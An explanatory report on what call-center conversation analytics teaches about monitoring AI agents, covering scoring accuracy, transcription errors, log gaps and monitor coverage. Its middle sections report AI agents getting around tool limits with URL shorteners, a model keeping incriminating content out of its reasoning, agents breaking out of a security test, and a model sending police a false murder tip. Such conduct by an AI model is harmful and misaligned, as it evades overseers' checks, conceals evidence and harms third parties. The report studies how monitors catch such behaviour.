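# What Conversation Analytics in Call Centers Teaches About Monitoring AI Agents at Scale

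## Scoring human workers and monitoring AI agents: how each works

Conversation analytics is software that transcribes, searches and scores a company's conversations with its customers. It comes from call centers, which closely measure the work of the people who answer their calls, emails and chats. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026), a study based on interviews with 34 call-center workers in the United Kingdom and Greece, reports that call centers employ more than 4% of the UK's working population. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes two waves in the technology's history. In the 1990s and 2000s, software tracked call volumes, distributed calls among workers and monitored their performance. Since the mid-2010s, AI tools have made monitoring and coaching closer and more tailored, and chatbots and voicebots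 have begun serving some customers in place of workers.

Companies now also run AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, browsers or code. Call centers also call their human workers "agents". An AI agent may refund a customer or rewrite part of a company's software, and it leaves a log. People can't read millions of logs, so companies have a second AI model read them and mark what looks wrong. Call centers gave their software much the same job years earlier, so they have had time to find out how it fails.

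### Review by hand

In the older method, a reviewer, usually a supervisor or quality analyst, picks a recorded call, listens to it and fills in a scorecard. The scorecard is a fixed list of questions about the conversation. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives two typical questions, whether the worker greeted the customer and whether they acknowledged the customer's concern. The answers can produce a numerical score, and a coaching session may follow. Reviewers typically hear less than 5% of calls.

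Some workplaces may fall well below that. A worker at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Greece told Dencik and colleagues about two evaluations a week, which counted towards a bonus along with other statistics. If such a worker takes 50 calls a day, five days a week, two evaluated calls are under 1% of the total. If the worker makes a serious mistake in one call out of 200, a reviewer will come across one about once every two years. The bonus also depends partly on which two calls are picked each week.

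Firms also turned to automated review to cut costs and score calls more consistently. Manual review is slow and requires trained people, and two reviewers may score the same call differently. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) describes how the contact-center company Gap S.r.l.u. replaced its hand-picked sample with speech analytics. The new process checks whether a call belonged to the service, whether the worker recorded its outcome correctly and whether the worker was polite. Supervising staff reported a 15% improvement in the overall quality of the process, though it is unclear what that percentage measures.

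### From a recording to a score

In an invented example, a customer calls an appliance shop to ask for a refund because a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The shop's rules require the worker to check the customer's identity, confirm that the order is less than 30 days old, enter the refund in the payment system and say when the money will arrive. The call takes six minutes and ends with the worker saying that the refund has gone through.

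The phone system records the audio and, in some centers, the worker's screen. A speech-to-text model then turns the audio into a timestamped transcript. Next, the software works out who said what, a step engineers call diarization. *What the Waveform Knows* (2026) describes a system with two ways of doing this. The simpler one treats silences as changes of speaker. The other converts stretches of speech into lists of numbers that describe the voice, then groups stretches with similar numbers. In the kettle call, the simpler method could mistake a customer who pauses to find the order number for two people.

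A scorer is software that reads a finished transcript and answers questions about it or gives it a score. Scorers predate today's language models (IBM built an early automatic one), and many products still use keyword rules, such as answering yes to the greeting question if the worker says one of the approved greetings. A language model can instead read the whole transcript along with the question, then answer based on what the conversation means. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, tested models on this task using real calls from Dialpad, the communications company where they work. Each call came with one to ten yes/no questions about service quality, or with two to twenty about procedure, such as whether the worker verified the caller's identity. The kettle call would need about four questions. Three concern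 things the worker said aloud, and the other concerns the refund, which happened in the payment system.

### What the products measure

*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, is the fullest public survey of these products. Christl reviewed several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a leading vendor that says its software manages 720,000 workers, as well as marketing from its competitors. The study is therefore good evidence of what employers can buy, but Christl says it remains unclear how they set up the software and which parts they leave switched off.

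Genesys software times nearly everything workers do, including talking, holding, paperwork after a call, and breaks. It searches transcripts for phrases that managers want to hear and phrases they want workers to avoid, such as "calm down" and "I just work here." It can also give phrases positive or negative points and add them up. In one of the company's sample reports, the customer scores −30 and the worker +27 on a call of three and a half minutes, for a total of −3.

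The competitors' products overlap a good deal. NICE and Verint sell call recording, speech analytics and performance monitoring. Amazon offers full-text transcript search and recording for performance assessment, and Google sells speech analytics with step-by-step help for workers during calls. CallMiner gives each worker a single quality score, 87.5 in its demonstration. Several vendors, including Cogito and Observe.AI, also claim to score emotion from the voice. In written comments to a US Senate forum in 2023, the union official Ameenah Salaam said that Cogito, CallMiner and XSell HiPER claim to measure workers' tone of voice, speaking pace and adherence to the script for employers.

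The numbers then go to a dashboard, where a supervisor can rank workers, open the calls behind a low score and set alerts for a forbidden phrase or a long hold. Employers use the scores differently. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some that used automated call assessment purely for coaching, and workers took up the suggestions that made sense to them. Others fed it straight into performance evaluations, which tended to leave out the context of the call. NICE sells a module that ties pay to scores. In its demonstration, a worker receives $1,000 based on handling time, punctuality, customer satisfaction and a quality score. Workers can also lose their jobs over these measures. An interviewee at the British telecoms company BT told Dencik and colleagues about an older colleague who listened to the customer first and did the work afterwards. His cases took too long, and the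 company eventually pushed him out.

### From an AI agent's log to a flag

When an AI agent handles the kettle case over chat, the transcript holds both sides' messages and the agent's tool calls, first to the order database and then to the payment system, with what each returned. For some AI agents, it also includes the model's written reasoning. If the logging is complete, the shop has a record of steps that the worker's call did not capture.

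Software that reads such a transcript and scores it is a monitor. Dialpad's version resembles a scorecard. The second half of the test by Laskar and colleagues gave models an AI agent's instructions, the company's policies, the conversation and the tool-call log. The models had to classify how the task ended (success, failure, partial success, a proper transfer to a human, or a proper recognition that the request was out of scope) and determine whether the AI agent had made up an action. They also rated five qualities from 1 to 5, including adherence to the workflow and correct use of tools. A fixed rule turned the answers into a pass or a fail. The test used the same 22 models to score the workers' calls in the first half and the AI agent's logs in the second.

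Simple rules are still useful alongside a model's judgement. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through 500 support scenarios with simulated customers and tools. A simple program checked whether the AI agent had called every tool the task required, whether it had recovered after trying to use a tool it did not have, and whether the conversation had ended. Language models judged the rest, including whether the AI agent had claimed an action it never took. In the kettle case, this would mean writing "your refund is on its way" without having called the payment system.

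AI agents in customer service are the closest parallel to call-center workers, but companies also monitor agents that never deal with customers. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs after a session ends. GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It sorts what it finds by category and severity and flags suspicious transcripts for human review. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in about five months and sent reviewers about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

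When a reviewer confirms a flag, the remedies differ from those available to a call-center supervisor. The company can rewrite the AI agent's instructions, take a tool away from it or train the model further. The appliance shop, for example, might forbid its AI agent to mention a refund until the payment system has returned a confirmation number.

### Recall, precision and their relatives

One thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. The rate could be this low because the AI agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most misbehavior. Distinguishing these explanations requires four counts, which are available for the invented shop. Its AI agent has handled 10,000 refund chats, and in 100 of them it promised a refund but never issued it.

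| | Refund promised, never issued | Harmless | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All chats | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain the problem: 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. So although the monitor catches most of the bad chats, a reviewer at the shop will find nothing wrong in about six out of seven flagged chats. Outside an invented example like this one, the number of missed chats, here 20, is hard to find because someone has to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag.

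The research often uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two reviewers each pass 90% of calls at random, they will agree on 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 91% is only halfway from chance to perfect, a kappa of 0.5. In the study with simulated customers by Laskar and colleagues, the five AI judges had a similar average kappa, 0.524, on whether an AI agent had passed.

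AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold for flagging a transcript, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors but less useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Jobs, training and copies

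Human workers have jobs to lose, and they can object to how they are monitored. Contracts of the Communications Workers of America, the union for which Salaam speaks, require notice of monitoring sessions, limit their number and reserve them for coaching instead of discipline. In a 2025 survey, two-fifths of US union members said their contracts had terms on automated management or surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Workers' objections can also alert an employer to faults in the software. For example, workers told the union that some systems prompt them to give answers that break company policy, and that they can be disciplined for following the prompt. The kettle-refunding AI agent has no wage, contract or union representative, so its operator will probably have to find the monitor's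 faults some other way.

The second difference is that a company can train an AI agent on the monitor's scores. A human worker who gets a poor score may take the advice, ignore it or look for another job. Training changes the model itself, making whatever scored well more likely, even if the score was wrong. Monitoring alone doesn't change the model unless the company decides to train on the scores.

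Copies of an AI agent are more likely than human workers to share the same mistakes, because they run on the same model and usually the same instructions. One worker's bad habit spoils only that worker's calls. But if the model misreads a certain error message from the payment system as a confirmation, every copy that receives the message is liable to misread it. Such a mistake is also easier to fix than workers' separate habits, since one correction reaches every copy. The monitor is also one model run many times, so the 20 chats it missed in the table may well come from the same mistake made 20 times.

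## What the recording and the transcript leave out

The scorer works only from the transcript, so if the speech-to-text model drops one of the worker's sentences from the kettle call, the scorer marks the worker as though they had never said it.

### How words get lost

A speech-to-text model splits the recording into short slices and picks the most likely words based on the sounds and the surrounding words. It does well when one person speaks clearly into a good microphone, but call center audio is rarely that clean. Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Colleagues talk in the background, and the customer may be driving. When two people speak at once on a single audio channel, the model may keep only one person's words or mix the two.

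The software can also attribute a correctly transcribed sentence to the wrong speaker. If a customer snaps "don't tell me to calm down" and the software attributes the line to the worker, the worker may lose points for using a forbidden phrase. Some models also write words that nobody said. They learn to produce plausible text, so they can transcribe hold music or silence as a fluent sentence. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will find such a sentence harder to spot than a garbled word because it looks normal.

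Engineers measure these losses with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words the person actually spoke. If the worker says "your refund will arrive within five working days" and the transcript has "nine" instead of "five", the rate is one error in eight words, or 12.5%. Dropping "your" would give the same rate and do no harm, so a low rate does not guarantee that the important words are right.

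An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues tested five commercial systems on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Those recordings were not phone calls, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since, so the figures are weak evidence about today's products. To find out whether its own software has such a gap, a call center has to measure error rates for each accent on its own calls.

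Even a perfect transcript leaves out some of what happened. Field's *Technologists Are Creating Artificial Intelligence to Help Us Tap Into Our Humanity* describes how the insurer MetLife uses Cogito's software, which listens to calls and prompts workers to do things like speak more slowly or show more empathy. In one case, a worker and a customer were laughing together, and the software treated them as talking over each other. Their laughter did overlap, so the software may have measured the overlap correctly but misinterpreted it.

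The software also prompted a MetLife worker, Conor Sprouls, several times during one call for being slow to respond. Sprouls said this was common when looking for the documents on a claim. The recording has only the silence, while the reason for it was on his screen. Field doesn't report how often such mistakes happened, and Sprouls thought the software got better with use.

### A 12-word legal notice

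Small error rates matter most when a rule requires exact words. Suppose the appliance shop sells a protection plan, and the worker must read out this notice: "You may cancel within fourteen days and will not pay a fee." If each of the 12 words independently has a 10% chance of being transcribed wrongly, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.9 to the 12th power, or about 28%. A rule that requires an exact match would therefore fail about 72% of the workers who read the notice perfectly.

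The shop could loosen the rule and accept any transcript with at least 10 of the 12 words right. That would pass 89% of correct readings. But it would also pass about 70% of readings in which the worker leaves out "not" and so tells the customer the opposite of the truth, because the omission counts as only one of the two permitted errors. A compromise is to allow two errors as long as neither falls on "fourteen" or "not".

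| Rule | Correct readings that pass | Readings without "not" that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 words match | 28% | almost none |
| At least 10 words match | 89% | 70% |
| At least 10 match, including "fourteen" and "not" | 75% | almost none |

Under the compromise, a quarter of correct readings still fail the check, and the shop would need a reviewer to listen to those recordings before anyone blames the worker. Using a language model to judge the notice by its meaning is another form of looser matching. The model will probably accept many garbled words, but it may also fail to catch a missing "not".

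Real errors cluster, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent causes many errors in the same call. Suppose four calls in five are clear, with an error rate of 2%, and the fifth is bad, with a rate of 42%. The average is still 10%, but exact matching now passes 63% of correct readings, compared with 28% when errors are spread evenly. It passes 78% of correct readings on clear calls and about one in 700 on bad ones. Accepting readings with at least 10 of the 12 words right raises the pass rate to nearly 100% on clear calls but only 6% on bad ones.

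So looser matching helps least on the calls where it is most needed. If poor connections cause the bad calls, the failures will be spread across the staff over a few months. If the software transcribes certain accents badly, the same workers will fail repeatedly, and their scores will look like those of people who refuse to read the notice. This can happen even at low error rates. If errors are independent, a worker whose words are mistranscribed 3% of the time passes the exact-match rule on 69% of correct readings, while a colleague with a 6% rate passes on 48%.

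### What an AI agent's log can lack

An AI agent that works in text has no accent or bad phone line to garble its log, but the log can still be incomplete, and the monitor, like the scorer, has only the record. For example, the kettle-refunding AI agent might ask the payment system for a refund and get back "accepted, awaiting manual approval". If the log stores the request without the reply, the monitor sees a refund request followed by a cheerful message to the customer, and nothing looks wrong. A coding agent can also start a program it has written and end its session while the program keeps running. The log then contains the command that started the program, but perhaps nothing about what the program did over the next hour.

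Those two cases are invented, but real AI agents have taken actions that would be hard to follow in a log with little detail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's AI model, Claude, using URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A shortened URL doesn't show where it leads, so a monitor can't tell which site the agent reached unless the log also records the final destination.

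The model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also has more control over what it writes there. A company could therefore log every word Astra produces and still have less evidence of misconduct than with the older model. Call centers offer no close parallel because they never had a record of what workers were thinking.

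### Runs that nobody reads

A company can also leave out whole classes of runs. The monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 had covered tens of millions of coding runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's AI agents had broken out of a security test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, gives a fuller account. Monitoring had concentrated on the company's internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It did not cover all of the other runs in which a model used tools.

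OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it also monitored all tool use inside the company, and later the tool use of outside customers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored, which may explain why a company would want to leave some runs unmonitored.

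OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that look at the model's internal activity. The next three are a model that reviews what happened, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. In the August version of the system, the probes ran on every token, or fragment of text, that the model produced, and passed anything suspicious to slower, more expensive checks of the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Because the probes don't depend on what the model writes, they could pick up some of what is missing from Astra's reasoning, but they can't help with a run that the system doesn't cover.

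### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the test had Claude invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

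Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator, so a complaint from outside was unlikely.

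The most likely reason for the delay is that no person or automated system had read the transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had "missed" evaluations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases live, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Linking this to the delay is an inference, because it was published four weeks before the company found the tip. The inference fits the fact that the message survived, as Anthropic was able to quote it in October.

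That summer, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from recent evaluations of pre-release models, looking for cases where a model had broken out of its test environment or someone had set the environment up wrongly. That search would probably have missed the tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025 and filling in a form on a public website is not a breakout.

A monitor that did read the transcript might have passed it too. The test's instructions barred Claude from logging in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", in Anthropic's words as quoted by Bot Mutiny. A monitor that only compared Claude's actions with that list might have found no clear violation. Call centers have the same problem when a worker does something harmful that no question on the scorecard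 covers.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far, including this one, had minimal real-world impact. That is plausible for a tip that ended up in spam. But if the company read only a sample of a test's transcripts, there may be more cases than it found. After the discovery, Anthropic shut down the test and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

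### Finding the gaps

A sensible first safeguard is to list everything a worker or AI agent can do and note whether each item is recorded and whether anyone or anything reads the record. For the kettle call, the list would include the audio, the worker's screen, the order database, the payment system and any messages to colleagues. For an AI company, it would include training, evaluations, use by staff, use by customers and work done by contractors.

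Contractors are easy to leave out of an inventory of what is monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a risk assessment Anthropic made in February 2026 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed that month from very low to low. Filters that block dangerous answers are different from monitors that read an AI agent's transcript, but an inventory should show where either is missing.

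The people who draw up an inventory can overlook a platform as easily as those who set up the monitoring, so it helps to compare the list with records kept for another purpose. If the computing bill shows a million runs and the monitor has received 900,000 transcripts, the company has to explain the other 100,000 runs. The shop could likewise compare the refunds in its payment system with those in its transcripts.

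The log also needs testing. A call center can ask workers with different accents to read the same text over its ordinary phone lines, then compare the transcripts with the text. It should report the error rate for each accent and count mistakes in words like "not" separately. An AI company can give an AI agent a harmless task made up of known steps, including a tool call that fails and a program that keeps running after the session ends. Engineers then check whether every step and result appears in the log.

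OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Tests on recorded incidents can show whether a monitor notices what is in the log, but they can't reveal what the log never captured. Simulated attacks can reveal those gaps if the testers keep their own list of what the AI agent did.

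Companies should also measure the time to detection, from when something happens to when someone finds out. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts is measured from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so it doesn't cover actions the system misses. The starting point makes a large difference. In a separate incident on the same contractor platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and their way in stayed open for several weeks. The company learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web.

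The average detection time for known incidents will look too good, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. A company can estimate how many it misses by planting test events. Suppose it plants 100 harmless violations, and its monitors find 60 within an hour and never find the other 40. The average detection time for the violations found is under an hour, but the company also knows that its monitors missed 40%, because it planted the violations itself.

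## How often automated scores are wrong

An automated scorer can make mistakes even when the transcript is complete and accurate. Counting those mistakes requires knowing the right answers. In call centers, these nearly always come from people who have listened to the same calls, and those people often disagree with each other.

### How far human evaluators agree

*Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017) measured how often human evaluators agreed when scoring calls to Dutch medical phone lines, where nurses decide how urgently a caller needs a doctor. Eight evaluators scored 114 real calls on 24 items, each from 0 to 4. They had rated such calls for 5.5 years on average and received four hours of training plus exercises at home. Two evaluators from outside the nurse's own organization gave the same score 45% of the time and came within one point of each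 other 73% of the time. If both had picked scores at random, those figures would be 20% and 52%.

Evaluators' scores were identical 52% of the time on medical items, 39% on communication items, and only 25% on whether the nurse paid attention to the caller's experience. Commercial scorecards have plenty of questions like that last one. When the evaluators rescored some of the calls four weeks later, they matched their own earlier scores 55% of the time, so differences in strictness between people explain only part of the disagreement. These figures are a rough guide for customer service, where the calls are less technical and many questions need only a yes or a no.

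Simpler categories produce more agreement. Ahmed, Sivarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven subjective performance evaluation*, asked two experienced supervisors to sort 859 short recordings from an Egyptian real-estate call center. They decided whether each one concerned the technical core of the job or something that leaves room for opinion, such as the worker's manner or the customer's mood. The supervisors agreed on 772 recordings (90%, kappa 0.767). But they did not score the workers, and they might still have disagreed about how well the workers did on the parts that leave room for opinion.

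Human mistakes also distort the measured accuracy of software. Suppose evaluators each answer a yes/no question correctly on 90% of calls and make their mistakes independently. A perfect scorer tested against one of them would appear to be 90% accurate, because each of the evaluator's mistakes would be counted as the scorer's. A majority vote of three such evaluators is right 97% of the time, so it is a much better standard to test against.

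*Automated Quality Monitoring for Call Centers Using Speech and NLP Technologies* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006) describes an early automated scorer built for IBM's own help desk. The researchers had no calls that two people had scored, so they couldn't tell whether the software disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other.

### IBM's classifier and its baseline

Two years later, IBM tried again with calls to a car company. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) describes software that looked for 20 features of a call, including long silences, filler words and stock phrases. From these it estimated whether the call satisfied each question on the scorecard, combined the results into a total and labelled the call good or bad. Park trained the software on 310 calls and tested it on 77 others. The software labelled 72.7% of the test calls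 correctly, which Park considered "very promising".

Human evaluators had rated 54 of those 77 test calls good and 23 bad, so a program that rated every call good would have been right 70.1% of the time. IBM's classifier got 56 right, and with so few calls the two-call difference could easily be luck. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, the accuracy of some trivial rule on the same calls. If 95% of workers greet the customer, a scorer that is 93% accurate on the greeting question does worse than a program that always answers yes.

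The classifier was much better at ranking calls than at labeling them. Of the 15 calls it scored lowest, 12 were bad, while 15 calls picked at random would have included four or five bad ones. It could have helped a supervisor choose which calls to hear, even though its labels were barely more accurate than giving every call the same label. Zweig and colleagues had found a similar result at the help desk, where ranking identified about three times as many bad calls as random sampling for the same amount of listening.

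In a later trial, two supervisors scored 108 new calls, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 60%. The classifier matched the less experienced supervisor on 56% of calls and the more experienced one on 67%, though the more experienced one scored only 24 calls. Park attributed the drop to differences between the new calls and the training calls, and to a rough conversion of the supervisors' scores. The supervisors skipped nine of the 24 questions because they couldn't see the company's database.

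Park also compared 76,460 automatic scores with 3,989 human ones, without matching them call by call. The averages were close (86.3 and 83.5), and both methods rated about 73% of calls good. Park's conclusion that the system "simulates human monitoring very well" doesn't follow from these totals. A program that labelled a random 73% of calls good would produce the same share, and it would agree with the human evaluators on about 61% of individual calls. The classifier's agreement rate in the trial was roughly the same, although Park does not give the trial's mix of good and bad calls.

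### Twenty-two models on Dialpad's calls

Laskar and colleagues' Dialpad test, published in November 2026, is a better guide to current software. It compared 13 general language models with nine decision models, which choose from a list of allowed answers and give a probability for each. No model had extra training or worked examples for the tasks. Six of the eight tasks had a stored correct answer.

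| Task | Allowed answers | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the call meet a service-quality standard? | yes, no | 88.1% | 73.0% |
| Did the worker carry out a required step? | yes, no | 87.5% | 74.7% |
| What does the customer want? | 4 to 21 options | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Why did the customer call? | 30 labels | 82.7% | 45.7% |
| Which help article answers the question? | three articles or none | 79.0% | 38.6% |
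| How did the call end? | 30 labels | 55.2% | 27.1% |

The two yes/no tasks are the closest to an ordinary scorecard, and the strongest models got 86% to 88% of those answers right. Laskar and colleagues don't give the baseline, but they do report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a model's performance on the yeses and the noes. A model that always gives the same answer can't score above 50%. The best models scored 88% on service quality and 84% on required steps, so they were doing far more than repeating the common answer.

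Call outcomes were much harder to classify. With 30 possible labels, 55% accuracy is far better than random guessing but too low for judging any single call. Fourteen of the 22 models scored between 50% and 56% despite their different makers and sizes, which suggests that the labels are part of the problem. The labels came from Dialpad's stored operational data, and no documentation explains how they were chosen. If a worker solves half of a problem and transfers the customer for the rest, "resolved" and "transferred" are both defensible, but only one counts as correct. The models' true error rate on outcomes may therefore be lower than 45%.

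Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether its verdicts would change with the worker's name or tone.

### When the right answer is "none"

In the task of identifying what the customer wants, 144 of the 762 requests matched none of the listed options, so the right answer was "no intent". These requests were synthetic, unlike the calls. JEV, one of the nine decision models, was right on 92% of the requests that had a match and on 22% of those that didn't. Eight of the nine, including JEV, recognized only 6% to 27% of the unmatched requests. The failure is avoidable, since the ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, recognized 87%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general model, recognized 85%.

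The help-article task had the same problem. When none of the three articles was relevant, three leading decision models flagged this in 26% to 49% of cases, and a general model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did so in 28%.

The two scorecard tasks allowed only yes and no, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a question that doesn't apply. It is reasonable to infer that many would also force an answer there. The appliance shop's scorecard might include a question about whether the worker explained how to return the goods, even though the shop lets customers keep a cracked kettle. "No" would be literally correct, but the worker would lose a point without having done anything wrong. Likewise, a monitor limited to "success" and "failure" has no good option when the payment system has returned "accepted, awaiting manual approval" to the AI agent.

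A decision model's stated probability can help identify doubtful answers. When JEV gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 90%, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% overall. Judging from the number of confident mistakes, about 480 of its 762 answers passed that threshold, and slightly under half of the rest were right. On the yes/no tasks, three of the decision models were 91% to 96% accurate when they were this confident. A company could accept the confident answers and send the others to a stronger model or a person.

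On call outcome, though, four of the five leading decision models reached that confidence on only 14% to 28% of calls. The fifth, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, reached it on 44%, but only 75% of those answers were right. A high threshold also doesn't fix the tendency to avoid answering "none". JEV made 14 confident mistakes about what customers wanted, and in 12 of them it picked an intent for a request that had none.

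### Ten answers on one scorecard

If an automated scorer answers each question correctly 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every answer right on only 25% of ten-question scorecards. Such a scorecard will have 1.3 wrong answers on average.

| Accuracy on each question | Ten-question scorecards with no errors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
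| 99% | 90% |

If each question is worth ten points, one wrong "no" lowers a perfect score from 100 to 90. Two errors can also cancel out. If the scorer overlooks a skipped identity check and wrongly marks the greeting as missing, the total is correct, but the supervisor coaches the worker on greetings instead of identity checks.

Wrong answers, like misheard words, probably cluster on bad calls, so more of the other scorecards have no errors. In the most extreme case, 87% of scorecards would be entirely right and 13% entirely wrong.

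The consultancy McKinsey is more optimistic. Its *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated scoring could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, and mentions an unnamed financial company that passed 90%. It doesn't define accuracy, give the number of calls or explain how the correct scores were determined. The last omission matters because if manual scores are wrong at least a fifth of the time, they can't be the standard for measuring 90% accuracy. The estimate is not far above Dialpad's best results. Even if automated scoring were 90% accurate on each question, about two in three ten-question scorecards would contain a mistake.

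Independent error rates from live call centers are scarce. Laskar and colleagues work for a company in the industry. They tested stored calls and did not measure any effect on customers or workers. A call center that buys a scorer will probably have to measure the error rate itself.

### AI judges marking AI agents

Laskar and colleagues had no human answers to compare against for the 8,600 AI agent conversations in the Dialpad test, so they used two stronger models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5, as reference judges and measured how closely the 22 models agreed with them. GPT-5.6-Luna came closest to GPT-6.1-Sol on whether the AI agent had passed, with 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.65.

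Percentage agreement alone would be misleading here, for the same reason as with IBM's classifier. A small decision model called lev agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 83% of the pass verdicts, compared with 79% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. But lev's kappa was only 0.15, compared with 0.44 for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Lev's agreement rate and kappa imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because one verdict was much more common than the other.

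A company that wants a cheaper judge, such as JEV at $0.10 per 1,000 judgments or Gemini-3.8-Flash at $2.00, benefits from knowing how closely its verdicts match those of a stronger, more expensive model. But agreement doesn't measure how often either judge is right. Suppose the shop's AI agent falsely promises a refund in 20 of 1,000 chats and both judges miss all 20, perhaps because of a confident closing message. They agree on all 20 chats even though their recall is zero. If the cheaper judge had caught all 20, its measured agreement would have been lower.

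The two reference judges did not agree especially well with each other. They reached 0.62 on the study's combined measure, where 1 is perfect, while the much cheaper Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 0.65 with GPT-6.1-Sol. However, the reference judges ranked the 22 models almost identically, so the ranking is less likely to depend on which of them was used as the reference, though both could be making the same mistake.

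Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, checked its AI judges against people. For *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues had three analysts label conversations about card delivery and took the majority vote as the right answer. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, first with a short handwritten prompt and then with one that software had refined using the analysts' explanations.

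| Question about the AI agent | Always the commonest answer | Handwritten prompt | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it fail to reissue a card? | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Did it verify the customer's input? | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Did it check the delivery data? | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Was it concise? | 51% | 74% | 77% |

These are the company's own figures, but they are among the few for deployed AI agents that rest on human labels. On the question about verifying the customer's input, the handwritten prompt did worse than giving the same answer every time. The refined prompt got about three more conversations right than that constant answer, in a test set of only about 27.

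Gupta and colleagues also compared AI judges with one another. With the refined prompt for the reissue question, GPT-5 and o3 agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95, which shows that the two models applied the prompt in the same way. But Gupta and colleagues report accuracy only for GPT-4.1-mini, which matched the analysts on 82% of conversations, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 and o3 were any more accurate.

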